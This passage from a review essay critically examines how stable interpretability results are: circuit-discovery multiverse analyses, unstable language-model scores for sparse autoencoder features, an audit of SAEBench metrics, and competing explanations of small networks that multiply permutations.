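The average overlaps can be misleading. GPT-2 small scored 1.00 on subject–verb agreement, probably because the usual settings returned a circuit with only one edge. The Llama models scored only 0.39 and 0.34 on indirect object identification, but their circuits' output differed from the full model's on about two-thirds of the examples, so the low overlap is less worrying than it would be if the circuits worked. The circuits also varied only within a small part of the network. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once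 on the year task, the 330 resulting circuits together used only 464 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, although just 7 edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

### The grid of specifications

Mahale used AutoCircuit, a software library from Miller and colleagues, and took every option from published code. The seven choices were the discovery method, the ablation method, the type of corrupted sentence, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt variant and the random seed, which determines the sampled sentences.

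Five of the seven ablation methods use corrupted sentences, which come in four types, and the other two use none, so there are 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations. With seven discovery methods, two prompt variants and five seeds, the plan required 7 × 22 × 2 × 5 = 1,540 runs of circuit discovery. Each run gave 12 specifications, one for each combination of four metrics and three thresholds, for a total of 18,480.

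An error in the library's code crashed one of the seven discovery methods in all 220 of its runs. Mahale left the error unfixed because the library was itself under test. This left 15,840 specifications. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of them (52.3%), and the remaining 7,561 produced 3,218 distinct circuits.

The discarded specifications were unevenly spread across the metrics. Comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model's performance drops without the circuit, lost 0.3% of its specifications. Sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit performs alone, lost 77.9%. The other two metrics, based on the logit difference and on the distance between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's, lost 67.9% and 63.0%. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for a quarter of the planned grid but 52% of the results. Mahale knew about the imbalance from a small trial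 and disclosed it before locking the plan, but the remaining specifications are still unrepresentative of the grid.

Mahale fixed the decision rules on 6 August 2026 and timestamped the plan in a public repository before starting the main runs. The central prediction was that more than 20% of pairs of specifications would lead to different claims, with the lower end of the confidence interval also above 20%. If 89% of specifications gave one claim and 11% gave another, just under 20% of pairs would differ. Mahale also drafted an abstract for each outcome in advance, so that neither could later be presented as a surprise.

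### From circuits to claims

A fixed program, also part of the plan, turned each circuit into a written claim. In its main version, the claim states whether the circuit lies mostly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. All nine combinations occurred, in these shares:

| | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% |
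| Middle layers | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Late layers | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% |

The flip rate is the chance that two specifications drawn at random give different claims. If a claim has share *p*, both specifications give it with probability *p*², so the flip rate is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. The two largest squares are 0.1688 and 0.0811, and the other seven add up to 0.0186:

1 − (0.1688 + 0.0811 + 0.0186) = 0.7315

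The exact counts give 73.2% (confidence interval 72.5% to 73.8%). The highest possible value with nine claims is 88.9%, which occurs when all nine are equally common. The two most common claims contradict each other, since one places the behaviour in early layers and the other in late layers.

Mahale proposes a rule for when such a claim is "filable". The analyst declares the defensible specifications, runs them all and finds the share that gives the most common claim. With a tolerance of 5%, that share must be at least 95%. The 41.1% share is far too low for any of the tolerances Mahale tested (5%, 10% and 20%). The study also included coarser and finer claims, and claims written for a person affected by the system's decision. None passed, and even a claim with only two possible values reached 72.9%.

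The rule is attractive because a regulator need not decide which specification is correct. But for the same reason, passing it is weak evidence that a claim is true. A vague enough claim always passes, and so does a claim that every specification gets wrong in the same way. For example, the study's largest circuits, 2,692 in total with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, all gave a single claim at each size. An analyst who declared only 10,000-edge circuits defensible would therefore have had perfect agreement, but random circuits of that size also all give one claim.

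### Fixing one setting

If the problem came mainly from one choice, a standards body could prescribe an option for that choice. The table gives the flip rate Mahale found among specifications that used the same option for one choice but could differ on the others.

| Choice held the same | Planned options | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 7 | 70.1% |
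| Discovery method | 7 | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted sentence | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 5 | 73.1% |

Standardising the metric helps most, but still leaves 59.4%. The metric has the greatest influence on the claim, even though it explains only 0.7% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale). The combination of ablation method and corrupted sentences explains 78.8% of that variation, so researchers who looked only at circuit size could easily standardise the wrong thing.

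The options for the metric also differ more from one another than the options for any other choice. A circuit can be necessary without being sufficient, so using comprehensiveness or sufficiency as the metric may lead to different circuits for good reasons. Part of the fall from 73.2% to 59.4% probably occurs because the comparison no longer mixes metrics that measure different things.

A shared metric would not guarantee a good circuit either, because analysts using it could agree on the worse of two circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of equal size found by four discovery methods on four language-model tasks, including indirect object identification. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the discovery method, the circuit with the better score on a standard faithfulness metric reproduced the model's answers less well on new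 sentences. Some reversals are to be expected between nearly equal circuits, because the metric measures how close the output probabilities are, while the check on new sentences counts matching answers.

### How much of the disagreement is about size

The threshold rule set each circuit's size to one of ten values from 10 to 10,000 edges. The sizes were very unevenly distributed, with 2,492 circuits of 10 edges and 2,067 of 10,000, and this unevenness affects nearly every headline number.

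The two contradictory claims, "early, distributed" and "late, sparse", are an example. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges led to the same claim, and only these two claims are common enough to include that many circuits. "Late, sparse" can hardly describe a circuit that contains nearly a third of the network's edges, so the 10,000-edge circuits must account for about two-thirds of the "early, distributed" claims. The contradiction between early and late layers is therefore largely a contrast between huge circuits and tiny ones.

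The overlap figures have the same problem. Mahale reports a median Jaccard overlap of 4% and describes the circuits as nearly disjoint. But even if a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit, their overlap is only 0.1%. The number of circuits of each size implies that in 58% of pairs, one circuit is at least ten times as large as the other, so their overlap can't exceed 10%. The median therefore had to be 10% or lower, even if the large circuits had contained all the small ones.

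Because circuit size distorts the pooled results, Mahale also reports a stricter analysis that compares only circuits of the same size and reduces the claim to early, middle or late. The flip rate falls from 73.2% to 27.1% (confidence interval 25.5% to 28.6%), which still exceeds the preregistered 20%. The lower figure is a much better estimate of how often settings change where the behaviour seems to be located.

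Even the 27.1% is an average over very different cases. When size stays in the claim but only circuits of equal size are compared, the disagreement rate is almost the same, 27.5%, and Mahale breaks this figure down by size. About 40% of the pairs consist of two circuits with 5,000 edges or two with 10,000, and the disagreement rate for these is zero. Leaving them out raises the overall rate to 45%. But more than half of all the pairs consist of two 10-edge circuits, and the smallest circuits are correct on only about 51% of examples, which is no better than guessing if the measure compares the two names. Many competent analysts would never report such a circuit, so it is debatable whether those specifications are defensible.

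### Comparison with random circuits

Mahale also built a computational null by drawing random edges, with the same mix of circuit sizes, and running them through the same claim program. The prediction was that claims about discovered and random circuits would flip at indistinguishable rates. The prediction failed because, surprisingly, claims flipped more often for discovered circuits (73.2%) than for random ones (67.7%). At face value, claims are less stable when circuits are discovered than when their edges are picked at random.

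Circuit size again explains the difference. Every random circuit of 1,000 edges or more touches all 156 heads and MLPs in the network, so these circuits all produce the same claim. They make up 45% of the null, which lowers its flip rate. Comparing only circuits of equal size reverses the order, with flip rates of 27.5% for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones.

That comparison also includes sizes at which the null cannot vary. At 200 edges or fewer, where random circuits do give a variety of claims, the per-size figures give about 45% for discovered circuits and 73% for random ones. Discovery therefore finds something in the network that random selection does not, although the settings still have a large effect on the claim. Mahale concludes more generally that a multiverse analysis whose specifications select objects of different sizes should report results within each size, because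 the pooled figures can suggest the opposite conclusion.

### Different circuits, same computation?

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that it is common for two circuits to contain different edges but do the same thing. In such cases, the written claims would flip without any disagreement about the computation.

Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task, in which the model sees a random sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and must supply the next word. They varied how common the words were and kept the method, ACDC, fixed. They found 75 circuits, one for each combination of five Pythia models, five mixtures of words and three samples per mixture. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, only 21–27% of edges recurred in all three circuits for the same mixture. Yet a circuit's accuracy on another sample was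 between 99.0% and 101.7% of its accuracy on the sample used to find it.

They also took the edges found only in the circuits for one mixture of words and added them to the edges that all the circuits shared. These extra edges raised accuracy on the other mixtures by 81–97% as much as on their own, whereas specialised edges should have helped mainly with their own. To check that the test could detect real specialisation, they trained small networks to copy a word after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. In six networks where separate ablations had confirmed that the two rules used different components, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

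Mahale replies that the circuits in the multiverse do not behave alike. On average, two of them were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of examples. Circuits with the same accuracies but unrelated errors would agree on 59.7%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score here is about 0.015, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean no more agreement than expected by chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

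Kappa might be near zero in the copying study too, so the low kappa in Mahale's study does not settle how the two compare. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that their circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples in the four larger models, where average accuracy ranged from 88% to 96%. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time and make unrelated errors would agree on 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of examples, and at 96% accuracy they would agree on 92%. On these averages, the reported agreement is about what chance would produce. In Mahale's study, kappa stays below 0.05 even at the size where circuits are right 95% of the time and agree on 92% of examples.

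At that accuracy, a kappa near zero shows only that circuits fail on different examples. Those failures could reflect real differences in how the circuits work, or they could be noise from ablating the rest of the network, in which case the circuits could still share a mechanism. The transfer results are therefore better evidence for interchangeable circuits than the agreement figures. Applying the same transfer test to Mahale's circuits would show more directly than kappa whether they are interchangeable. Both studies could also be right, since Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly changed the words and Mahale changed the method.

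Preregistration prevented a related test from being changed later, but didn't make it informative. Mahale predicted that claims would differ more often than behaviour, by at least 10 percentage points, and found a gap of 33.4 points (73.2% minus 39.7%). But if a proportion *q* of circuits answers an example correctly, about 2*q*(1 − *q*) of pairs disagree on it, which is at most half. Once the flip rate for claims had reached 73.2%, the gap could hardly have been less than 23 points. Mahale does report that the gap fails the 10-point threshold at six of the ten circuit sizes, and is negative at five.

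### Would two analysts disagree?

Mahale presents the study as a test of what happens when two competent analysts use the same tool with different defensible settings. But the flip rate weights all surviving specifications equally, whereas analysts copy defaults, follow well-known papers and abandon settings that give poor circuits.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 80% of analysts use one default specification, which gives the most common claim, and the other 20% choose at random from the surviving specifications. Both members of a pair use the default with probability 0.64, and then they agree. With probability 0.32 only one does, and they disagree 58.9% of the time. With probability 0.04 neither does, and they disagree 73.2% of the time. The chance that they disagree is

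0.32 × 0.589 + 0.04 × 0.732 = 0.218

or about 22%. The grid and its results are the same as before. Of course, a shared default would produce agreement whether or not the default was any good. The flip rate is better understood as a measure of how much freedom the method leaves, and nobody has measured how competent analysts would use it on this task.

Mahale also calls the flip rate a lower bound, since the library lacks some defensible options, such as a newer ablation method. This does not follow, because adding those options would lower the flip rate if most of them led to the "early, distributed" claim.

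The study is a single-author preprint on one small model and one task. The effect of scale is hard to guess, because a larger network gives the claims more room to vary but may also contain a clearer mechanism. Mahale has preregistered a replication on Pythia-160m, with 924 circuit discovery runs and stated criteria for success and failure, and has promised to report it in a revision whatever the result. No revision appears to be available as of early October 2026.

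Mahale deserves credit for publishing the code, checking the headline figures with a separate script and reporting the breakdowns by size that weaken several of those figures. Most of the criticisms above rely on numbers from the paper itself. The broad conclusion still holds despite them. One reported setting cannot establish where GPT-2 small performs this task, because other settings with published precedents often give a different answer, even for circuits of the same size.

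### What it costs

Mahale does not report the computing time for the 1,320 runs that succeeded. The design saves computation by reusing each run for 12 specifications, and the later analysis needs no graphics processor. Mahale says that measuring stability takes little computation compared with the runs that produce the circuits. This is true of the analysis, but a researcher who wanted only one circuit would have needed only one of the 1,320 runs.

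The amount of computation a run needs depends mainly on how the program scores the edges. Méloux and colleagues estimate that exact scoring takes two passes through the network per edge and sentence, so 100 sentences in GPT-2 small would take 2 × 32,491 × 100, or about 6.5 million passes. Gradient methods need only a few passes per sentence, which makes 100 bootstrap repetitions or a large grid practical. ACDC is slower than gradient methods. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor) for their main extraction pipeline, an average of roughly 10 GPU-hours for each of its 75 circuits, across models of very different sizes. They write that this computing time limited how many samples and thresholds they could try.

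A useful multiverse could be much smaller than Mahale's. Holding the seed fixed lowered the flip rate by only 0.1 percentage points, so using one seed instead of five would have cut the runs from 1,320 to 264 with almost no effect on the result. Using one prompt variant as well would have left 132. A researcher with a new task would not know beforehand which choices are safe to fix, but a small pilot that varies one choice at a time could show which ones to vary in the remaining runs. Extra metrics and thresholds add much less computation because they reuse the same edge scores, and the choice of metric mattered most in this study.

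## Unstable scores for sparse autoencoder features

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many to read by hand, so researchers usually have language models describe and score them, as Heap and colleagues did. Like circuit discovery, this pipeline has its own settings. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied four of them and compared the effect with that of changing the SAE's architecture.

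### How a language model scores a feature

The researcher runs the network and the SAE on a collection of texts and selects those that activate a feature most strongly. Van der Ben and colleagues used 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens and kept up to ten per feature. One language model, the explainer, writes a sentence or two about what these examples have in common, such as "Diseases, infections, and medical conditions". A second model, the scorer, receives the description but not the activations, which it tries to predict.

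The study used four metrics. Two of them give an AUC, the chance that the scorer ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one.

| Metric | The scorer's task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | predict how strongly the feature activates, from 0 to 10 | correlation between predicted and actual activations |
| Detection | say which of 20 texts activate the feature (ten do) | AUC, where 0.5 is guessing |
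| Fuzzing | say whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature | AUC, where 0.5 is guessing |
| Purity | rate how clearly each text expresses the description | high if the texts that express it activate the feature most |

Van der Ben and colleagues scored about 250 features from each of two networks, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one choice at a time. The texts came from four corpora: the Pile and C4 (both general web text), Wikipedia, and code from GitHub. They made five random draws of ten examples from each feature's 100 most activating texts. The explainer was either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini, two small commercial models. They also had each description paraphrased three times and scored every version.

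### The intraclass correlation

A reliable score should depend mainly on the feature. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of score variance that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Suppose three features receive these scores under two draws. The last column contains the same scores as draw 2, assigned to different features.

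| Feature | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 2, rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

In the first two draws, each feature's scores differ by 0.2, so the variance within features is 0.2²/2 = 0.02. The features' averages are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, which have a variance of 0.09. Each average covers two draws, so noise accounts for 0.02/2 = 0.01 of that variance, and the variance between features is 0.08. The ICC is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.02) = 0.8.

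With the rearranged scores, the features' averages are 0.5, 0.55 and 0.45, which is less variation than noise alone would produce. The estimated variance between features and the ICC are therefore both negative. The average of each draw is unchanged, so a researcher who looked only at those averages would not notice the difference.

Van der Ben and colleagues treat an ICC below 0.5 as poor and an ICC of 0.75 or higher as good. The table lists their ICCs for Pythia, then Apertus.

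| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description barely changes simulation or detection scores, but drawing new examples makes almost every score unreliable. Fuzzing scores, which Heap and colleagues found could not distinguish trained networks from random ones, have poor reliability in every row. The paraphrase results may be slightly too high, because Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them for Pythia, the ICC for purity fell from 0.65 to 0.46, although the ICC for detection did not fall.

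A feature's score can be unstable even when its descriptions agree, so comparing the descriptions does not reveal the problem. For one Pythia feature, all five draws produced nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

### A draw that shifts every score

In the simulation results, the average over all features varied far more between random draws than it should have, which weakens the headline figure. With 239 Pythia features, the standard error of this average is about 0.02, but the five draws gave averages of 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. The pattern was almost the same on Apertus, a different network with a different SAE, where the averages were 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13.

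Chance cannot plausibly explain this. Something about each draw raised or lowered the scores of nearly all features together, in both networks. Each draw may have picked the same ranks from every feature's list of 100 texts and presented them in the same order. Any tendency of the scorer to rate earlier texts higher would then affect every feature alike.

The ICC that van der Ben and colleagues used for draws counts such a shift as unreliability. A rough correction based on their means and standard deviations raises the ICC for simulation to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. Both values are still poor, so individual features' scores do change from draw to draw. But the shift inflates the draw's share of the variance, and it might cancel out when two SAEs are compared on the same draw.

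### Pipeline against architecture

Van der Ben and colleagues compared three SAE architectures (BatchTopK, Matryoshka and standard ReLU) and estimated how much each source contributes to the variance. In their table, the draw accounts for 50% of the variance for simulation on Pythia, the corpus for 38% and the architecture for 2%, but the paper's text gives 59% for the draw and less than 7% for the architecture. The architecture's largest share in the table is 15%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounts for 46%. In every case, the four pipeline choices together account for more than the architecture does. The five shares add up to about 100%, so they seem to leave out lasting differences between features.

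The comparison is somewhat biased against architecture because it sets four choices against one. It also uses individual scores, whereas a paper that proposes a new SAE usually compares averages over many features. Averaging cancels much of the noise in individual scores. On Apertus, average detection stayed between 0.599 and 0.604 across the five draws, but was 0.70 for the BatchTopK SAE and 0.62 for the other two. Taken alone, those figures suggest a real advantage for BatchTopK.

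However, the same BatchTopK SAE averaged only 0.62 in the experiment that compared explainers, with the same corpus and the same explainer and scorer (Gemini Flash for both). The experiments may have differed in how many features had fewer than ten activating texts. This incidental difference between two experiments in one paper was as large as the apparent effect of architecture. It supports van der Ben and colleagues' warning about comparing scores across papers better than the variance shares do.

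### Variation that may be real

A low ICC across draws, explainers or paraphrases is a defect, because none of these choices should affect how well a description fits a feature. However, a score can correctly change with the corpus. For example, a feature that responds to assembly language may be easy to describe from GitHub code and impossible to describe from Wikipedia.

Descriptions of one Pythia feature were about bacteria and disease on three of the corpora and about computer viruses on GitHub code. Its simulation scores were fairly high on all four, between 0.69 and 0.88, which would make sense if the feature responds to infection broadly. A researcher who used only one corpus would have given it a narrower label.

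Van der Ben and colleagues argue that specialisation cannot be the whole explanation, because scores also disagree between the Pile and C4, which contain similar text. The argument is reasonable, but their evidence is weak. The overlap they cite for this pair, 0.68 times what chance would give, is identical to the figure in their table for all pairs of corpora on Pythia, so it may not be specific to the Pile and C4. Changing the corpus also changes the examples, which alters the scores even within the Pile. Comparing two separate samples of the Pile with each other, and then with C4, would show how much the corpus itself adds to the disagreement.

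The corpus also determines which features a researcher can score. Of the sampled Pythia features, 258 had at least one activating text in the Pile, but only 143 had ten or more. Only 190 had at least one in each of the four corpora.

### Choosing the ten best features

Many studies use the scores to choose a few features to show in a figure or to steer the model. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how closely the ten best features under one condition matched the ten best under another. Their measure, the lift, is the Jaccard overlap divided by its expected value for random choices, which is approximately *k*/(2*N* − *k*) for *k* features out of *N*. A lift of 1 means the match is no better than chance.

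For detection on Apertus, the lift across draws was 0.99, about the level expected by chance, even though the average score hardly moved. With 159 features, two random sets of ten would overlap by about 10/308, or 0.03, and typically share one feature or none. On Pythia, the lift across paraphrases was 42.87, or nine shared features out of ten.

The scores are unstable partly because detection is a coarse measure. With ten activating texts and ten others, each yes-or-no verdict moves a feature's score by 0.05, about one standard deviation across features. Many features therefore tie, and one verdict can move a feature into or out of the top ten. Scoring more texts per feature would help.

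A low ICC also means that the best scores are partly luck. If the ICC is ρ, a feature selected for its high score will, on average, keep only a fraction ρ of its lead over the mean on a new draw. On Pythia, the mean detection score is about 0.62 and ρ is 0.178, so a feature that scores 0.75 on one draw will score about 0.62 + 0.178 × 0.13 = 0.64 on the next, on average. A figure of the ten best features should therefore report their scores from a new draw, for the same reason that the best layer needs a fresh test set.

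She can also average each feature's score over several draws. The reliability of an average over *m* draws is

*m*ρ / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

For detection scores on Pythia, averaging five draws raises reliability from 0.18 to 0.52, and averaging 14 would raise it to 0.75. On Apertus, where the reliability of a single draw (ρ) is 0.071, reaching 0.5 takes 14 draws.

In a steering study, a description score that is high by chance can lead the researcher to steer with the wrong feature. If the model's behaviour doesn't change, she cannot tell whether steering failed or she picked the wrong feature. More draws would not entirely solve this, because description scores don't depend on the SAE's decoder directions, which steering uses. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, shuffled an SAE's decoder so that each feature kept its activations but received another feature's direction.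 The average description score stayed at 0.790. A safer way to choose features for steering would be to measure their effect on the model's output, then test the chosen ones on new prompts.

### An audit of the standard benchmark

The shuffled decoder was a side experiment in Chanin's audit of SAEBench, a standard set of metrics for comparing SAEs. The audit ran three tests on six metrics, except where a metric could not be applied.

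In the first test, Chanin measured noise by scoring the same SAE five times with different random seeds, then calculated how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for a single run of each to distinguish them. The second test followed SAEs through training, assuming that a good metric should rise as the SAE improves. For the third, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, measured how closely each SAE's directions matched the true ones, and checked whether the metrics ranked the SAEs in the same order.

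Two metrics failed. Both measure how ablating features affects probes. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), the researcher trains a probe to recognise a profession from texts in which, for example, all the doctors are men, so the probe can rely on gender. She then ablates the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), she trains one probe for each of four professions, ablates the features that matter most to one probe, and measures how much more that probe's performance drops than that of the other three.

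The table compares them with two other metrics. Sparse probing measures the accuracy of a probe that may use only a few features. It generalises the single-feature probing in Korznikov and colleagues' study.

| Metric | Smallest reliable difference | Rank correlation with true quality | Trend during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 4 or 5 features | 0.012 | +0.65 to +0.76 | rises |
| Automatic description | 0.016 | cannot be tested | rises |
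| SCR, 10 features ablated | 0.031 | +0.65 | falls for 2 of 4 SAEs |
| SCR, 500 features ablated | 0.086 | −0.64 | falls for all 4 |
| TPP, 10 features ablated | about 0.04 | −0.03 | rises for all 4 |
| TPP, 500 features ablated | 0.039 | +0.60 | falls for all 4 |

For TPP with ten features, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the average score, 0.025. SCR depends heavily on the number of features ablated, which is a researcher degree of freedom. Better SAEs tend to score higher with ten features ablated but lower with 500, so a researcher who looked at both settings and reported only one could favour either of two SAEs. Even with ten, the usual setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than an artificial SAE that Chanin had given the true features.

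Chanin recommends avoiding both SCR and TPP. The case against SCR at its usual setting is less clear, since a correlation of +0.65 is respectable. That correlation ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed the artificial data, but each of those figures comes from only five trained SAEs.

The automatic description score was stable when averaged over 1,000 random features, with a standard deviation of only 0.004 between seeds. This is compatible with van der Ben and colleagues' results. Averaging 1,000 independent scores divides the noise by about 32, so a standard deviation of 0.004 would correspond to about 0.13 for a single feature. A researcher can therefore trust the average and still be badly misled about any one feature. Chanin did not vary the corpus or the explainer, so the 0.004 figure applies only to comparisons within one pipeline.

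Even the metrics that passed were often unreliable for detecting the small improvements that most papers on SAE design report. Chanin trained four variants of one architecture, differing in a single setting, with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores separated the variants convincingly, and four of those measure only reconstruction. On several of the others, each seed produced a different winner, so a researcher who trained each variant once would have reported a winner that depended on the seed. Chanin used one language model for this test, and three seeds give only a rough estimate of the noise.

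### Another seed, another dictionary

The seed also changes which features there are to score. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) first trained two SAEs on Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

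The two SAEs shared only 42% of their 32,768 features. Larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, shared 30%. These percentages correspond to Jaccard overlaps of 0.27 (0.42/1.58) and 0.18 (0.30/1.70). When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

Features without a partner in another SAE scored worse on average, but many had accurate descriptions. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.87. A good score for a feature in one SAE therefore doesn't guarantee that another SAE will contain that feature.

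Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAE dictionaries overlapped less than smaller ones. A defender of SAEs could say that the network has more real features than any one dictionary can hold, so each SAE finds a different part of them, but larger dictionaries might then be expected to overlap more. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one of several useful ways to divide up the activations, rather than a list of the features the network truly uses. This would be a case of non-identifiability. The amount of overlap also depends on the SAE's design and training. Older SAEs with a ReLU activation and a penalty on activity overlapped more than newer TopK SAEs, and longer training increased the overlap.

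### A checklist and a stability check

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a Minimum Reporting Checklist with five fields. It is much narrower than the checklists that conferences apply to all of machine learning.

| Field | What to report |
|---|---|
| Corpus | name, size and kind of text |
| Sampling | number of activating examples and how the researcher selected them |
| Draws | number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation |
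| Explainer | model name and version |
| Stability | the ICC, the lift of the best features, or both |

The first four fields need no extra runs, but the fifth needs at least one, because a single draw gives no information about stability. In the draw experiment, van der Ben and colleagues made about 25 language-model calls per feature across five draws. That is five calls per draw, presumably one to write the description and one for each metric. A second draw for 250 features would add about 1,250 calls, which would take about an hour and a quarter at their reported speed of roughly 1,000 calls an hour.

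Their Stability Check is a procedure for filling in the fifth field. The researcher repeats the evaluation several times while varying one factor, by default the draw, and calculates both measures. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the lift is at least 2. With five draws, the check adds four runs, or about 5,000 calls and five hours for each SAE. Chanin spent only about $30 on language-model calls to repeat the description metric five times on each of four SAEs. Checking whether features reappear with a new training seed costs far more, because the researcher has to train another SAE, which took Chanin between 3 and 12 hours on a data-centre GPU.

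None of the four metrics would have passed the check in van der Ben and colleagues' own study, since the highest ICC across draws was 0.35. The lift threshold, however, is lenient. With 239 features, a lift of 2 corresponds to an overlap of about 0.04, or fewer than one shared feature out of ten on average. A researcher who publishes a list of ten features should report how many of them reappear. The ICC is also hard to interpret alone, because it is low whenever the features' true scores are similar, even if the noise is small.

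The checklist has no field for the scorer, probably because the study used Gemini Flash throughout. Van der Ben and colleagues cite earlier work in which smaller scorers gave lower scores, so the checklist should include the scorer's name and version. They also studied only one layer per network, although they note that later layers tend to be harder to describe. The choices of scorer and layer are further researcher degrees of freedom, and a pipeline that passes the check on new draws could still give different results if either changed.

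## Rival explanations of small networks trained on group multiplication

Circuits and SAE scores often changed with the settings, but even a result that holds under every setting a researcher tries can leave the mechanism in doubt. This happened with some of the smallest networks in the field. Between February 2023 and October 2024, three teams each gave a different explanation of how such networks combine permutations.

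### The task

A permutation is a rearrangement, such as a shuffle of five cards in a row. Five cards have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible shuffles. Doing one shuffle and then another has the same effect as some single shuffle, called the product of the two. Mathematicians call the set of 120 shuffles a group because the product of any two is also in the set and every shuffle can be undone.

The network receives two shuffles and must pick their product from the 120 candidates. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs, so researchers can check all of them, which they could never do with a language model. For each shuffle, the network stores two lists of numbers, one for when the shuffle comes first and one for when it comes second. Each hidden neuron adds a number from the first shuffle's list to a number from the second shuffle's list, and a function called a ReLU replaces negative sums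 with zero. The output layer turns the results into a score for each candidate.

### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. A shuffle can be written as a 5 × 5 matrix, with a 1 in column *i* and row *j* if it moves the card in place *i* to place *j*, and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix for doing one shuffle after the other. On this account, the network looks up a matrix for each input, multiplies the two, and compares the result with the matrix of each candidate answer. The comparison amounts to counting the cards that both shuffles send to the same place, which gives 5 only for the right answer. The network they studied most closely used a more compact 4 × 4 version of the matrix, along with a number, +1 or −1, for whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number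 of swaps.

Chughtai and colleagues offered four kinds of evidence. The predicted comparisons explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores. Matrix entries accounted for nearly all the variance in the stored input numbers. The product's matrix could be read from the hidden neurons almost perfectly. Ablating the 4 × 4 product raised the network's loss (its average error) from 0.0000024 to 7.55, compared with about 4.8 for guessing. They then repeated the main measurements on seven groups and two architectures, with four seeds each, and got similar results.

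Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks of the same design on five-card shuffles and 100 on six-card shuffles. When they plotted the numbers entering one neuron, they saw only a few distinct values. Each value corresponded to a coset. In the simplest case, a coset is a set such as the 24 shuffles that move the card in place 1 to place 5.

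Suppose a neuron tests whether the product of two shuffles moves card 1 to place 5, and the five places have the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The first shuffle adds the number of the place where it puts card 1. The second subtracts the number of the place whose card it moves to place 5. The sum is zero if those two places are the same, in which case the product does move card 1 to place 5, and nonzero otherwise. The ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so another neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect them. When either neuron is active, the output layer favours candidates that do not move card 1 to place 5. There are 25 combinations of card and place, and checking all of them leaves one candidate.

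Stander and colleagues measured how much each neuron's input varied within the best-fitting cosets, relative to its total variation. The ratio was below 1 for more than 99.2% of neurons, and for most of those it was below one millionth. Removing the neurons with a ratio of 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-card networks. This is a weak test, because it removes only about one neuron per network. A much stricter cutoff removed 42 of the 128 neurons in the median network, and median accuracy was still 100%, although many networks failed.

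They concluded that most of the evidence that the networks use matrices is equally consistent with the networks using cosets. They could not find the matrix lookup or the matrix multiplication, except where the matrix is just the number +1 or −1.

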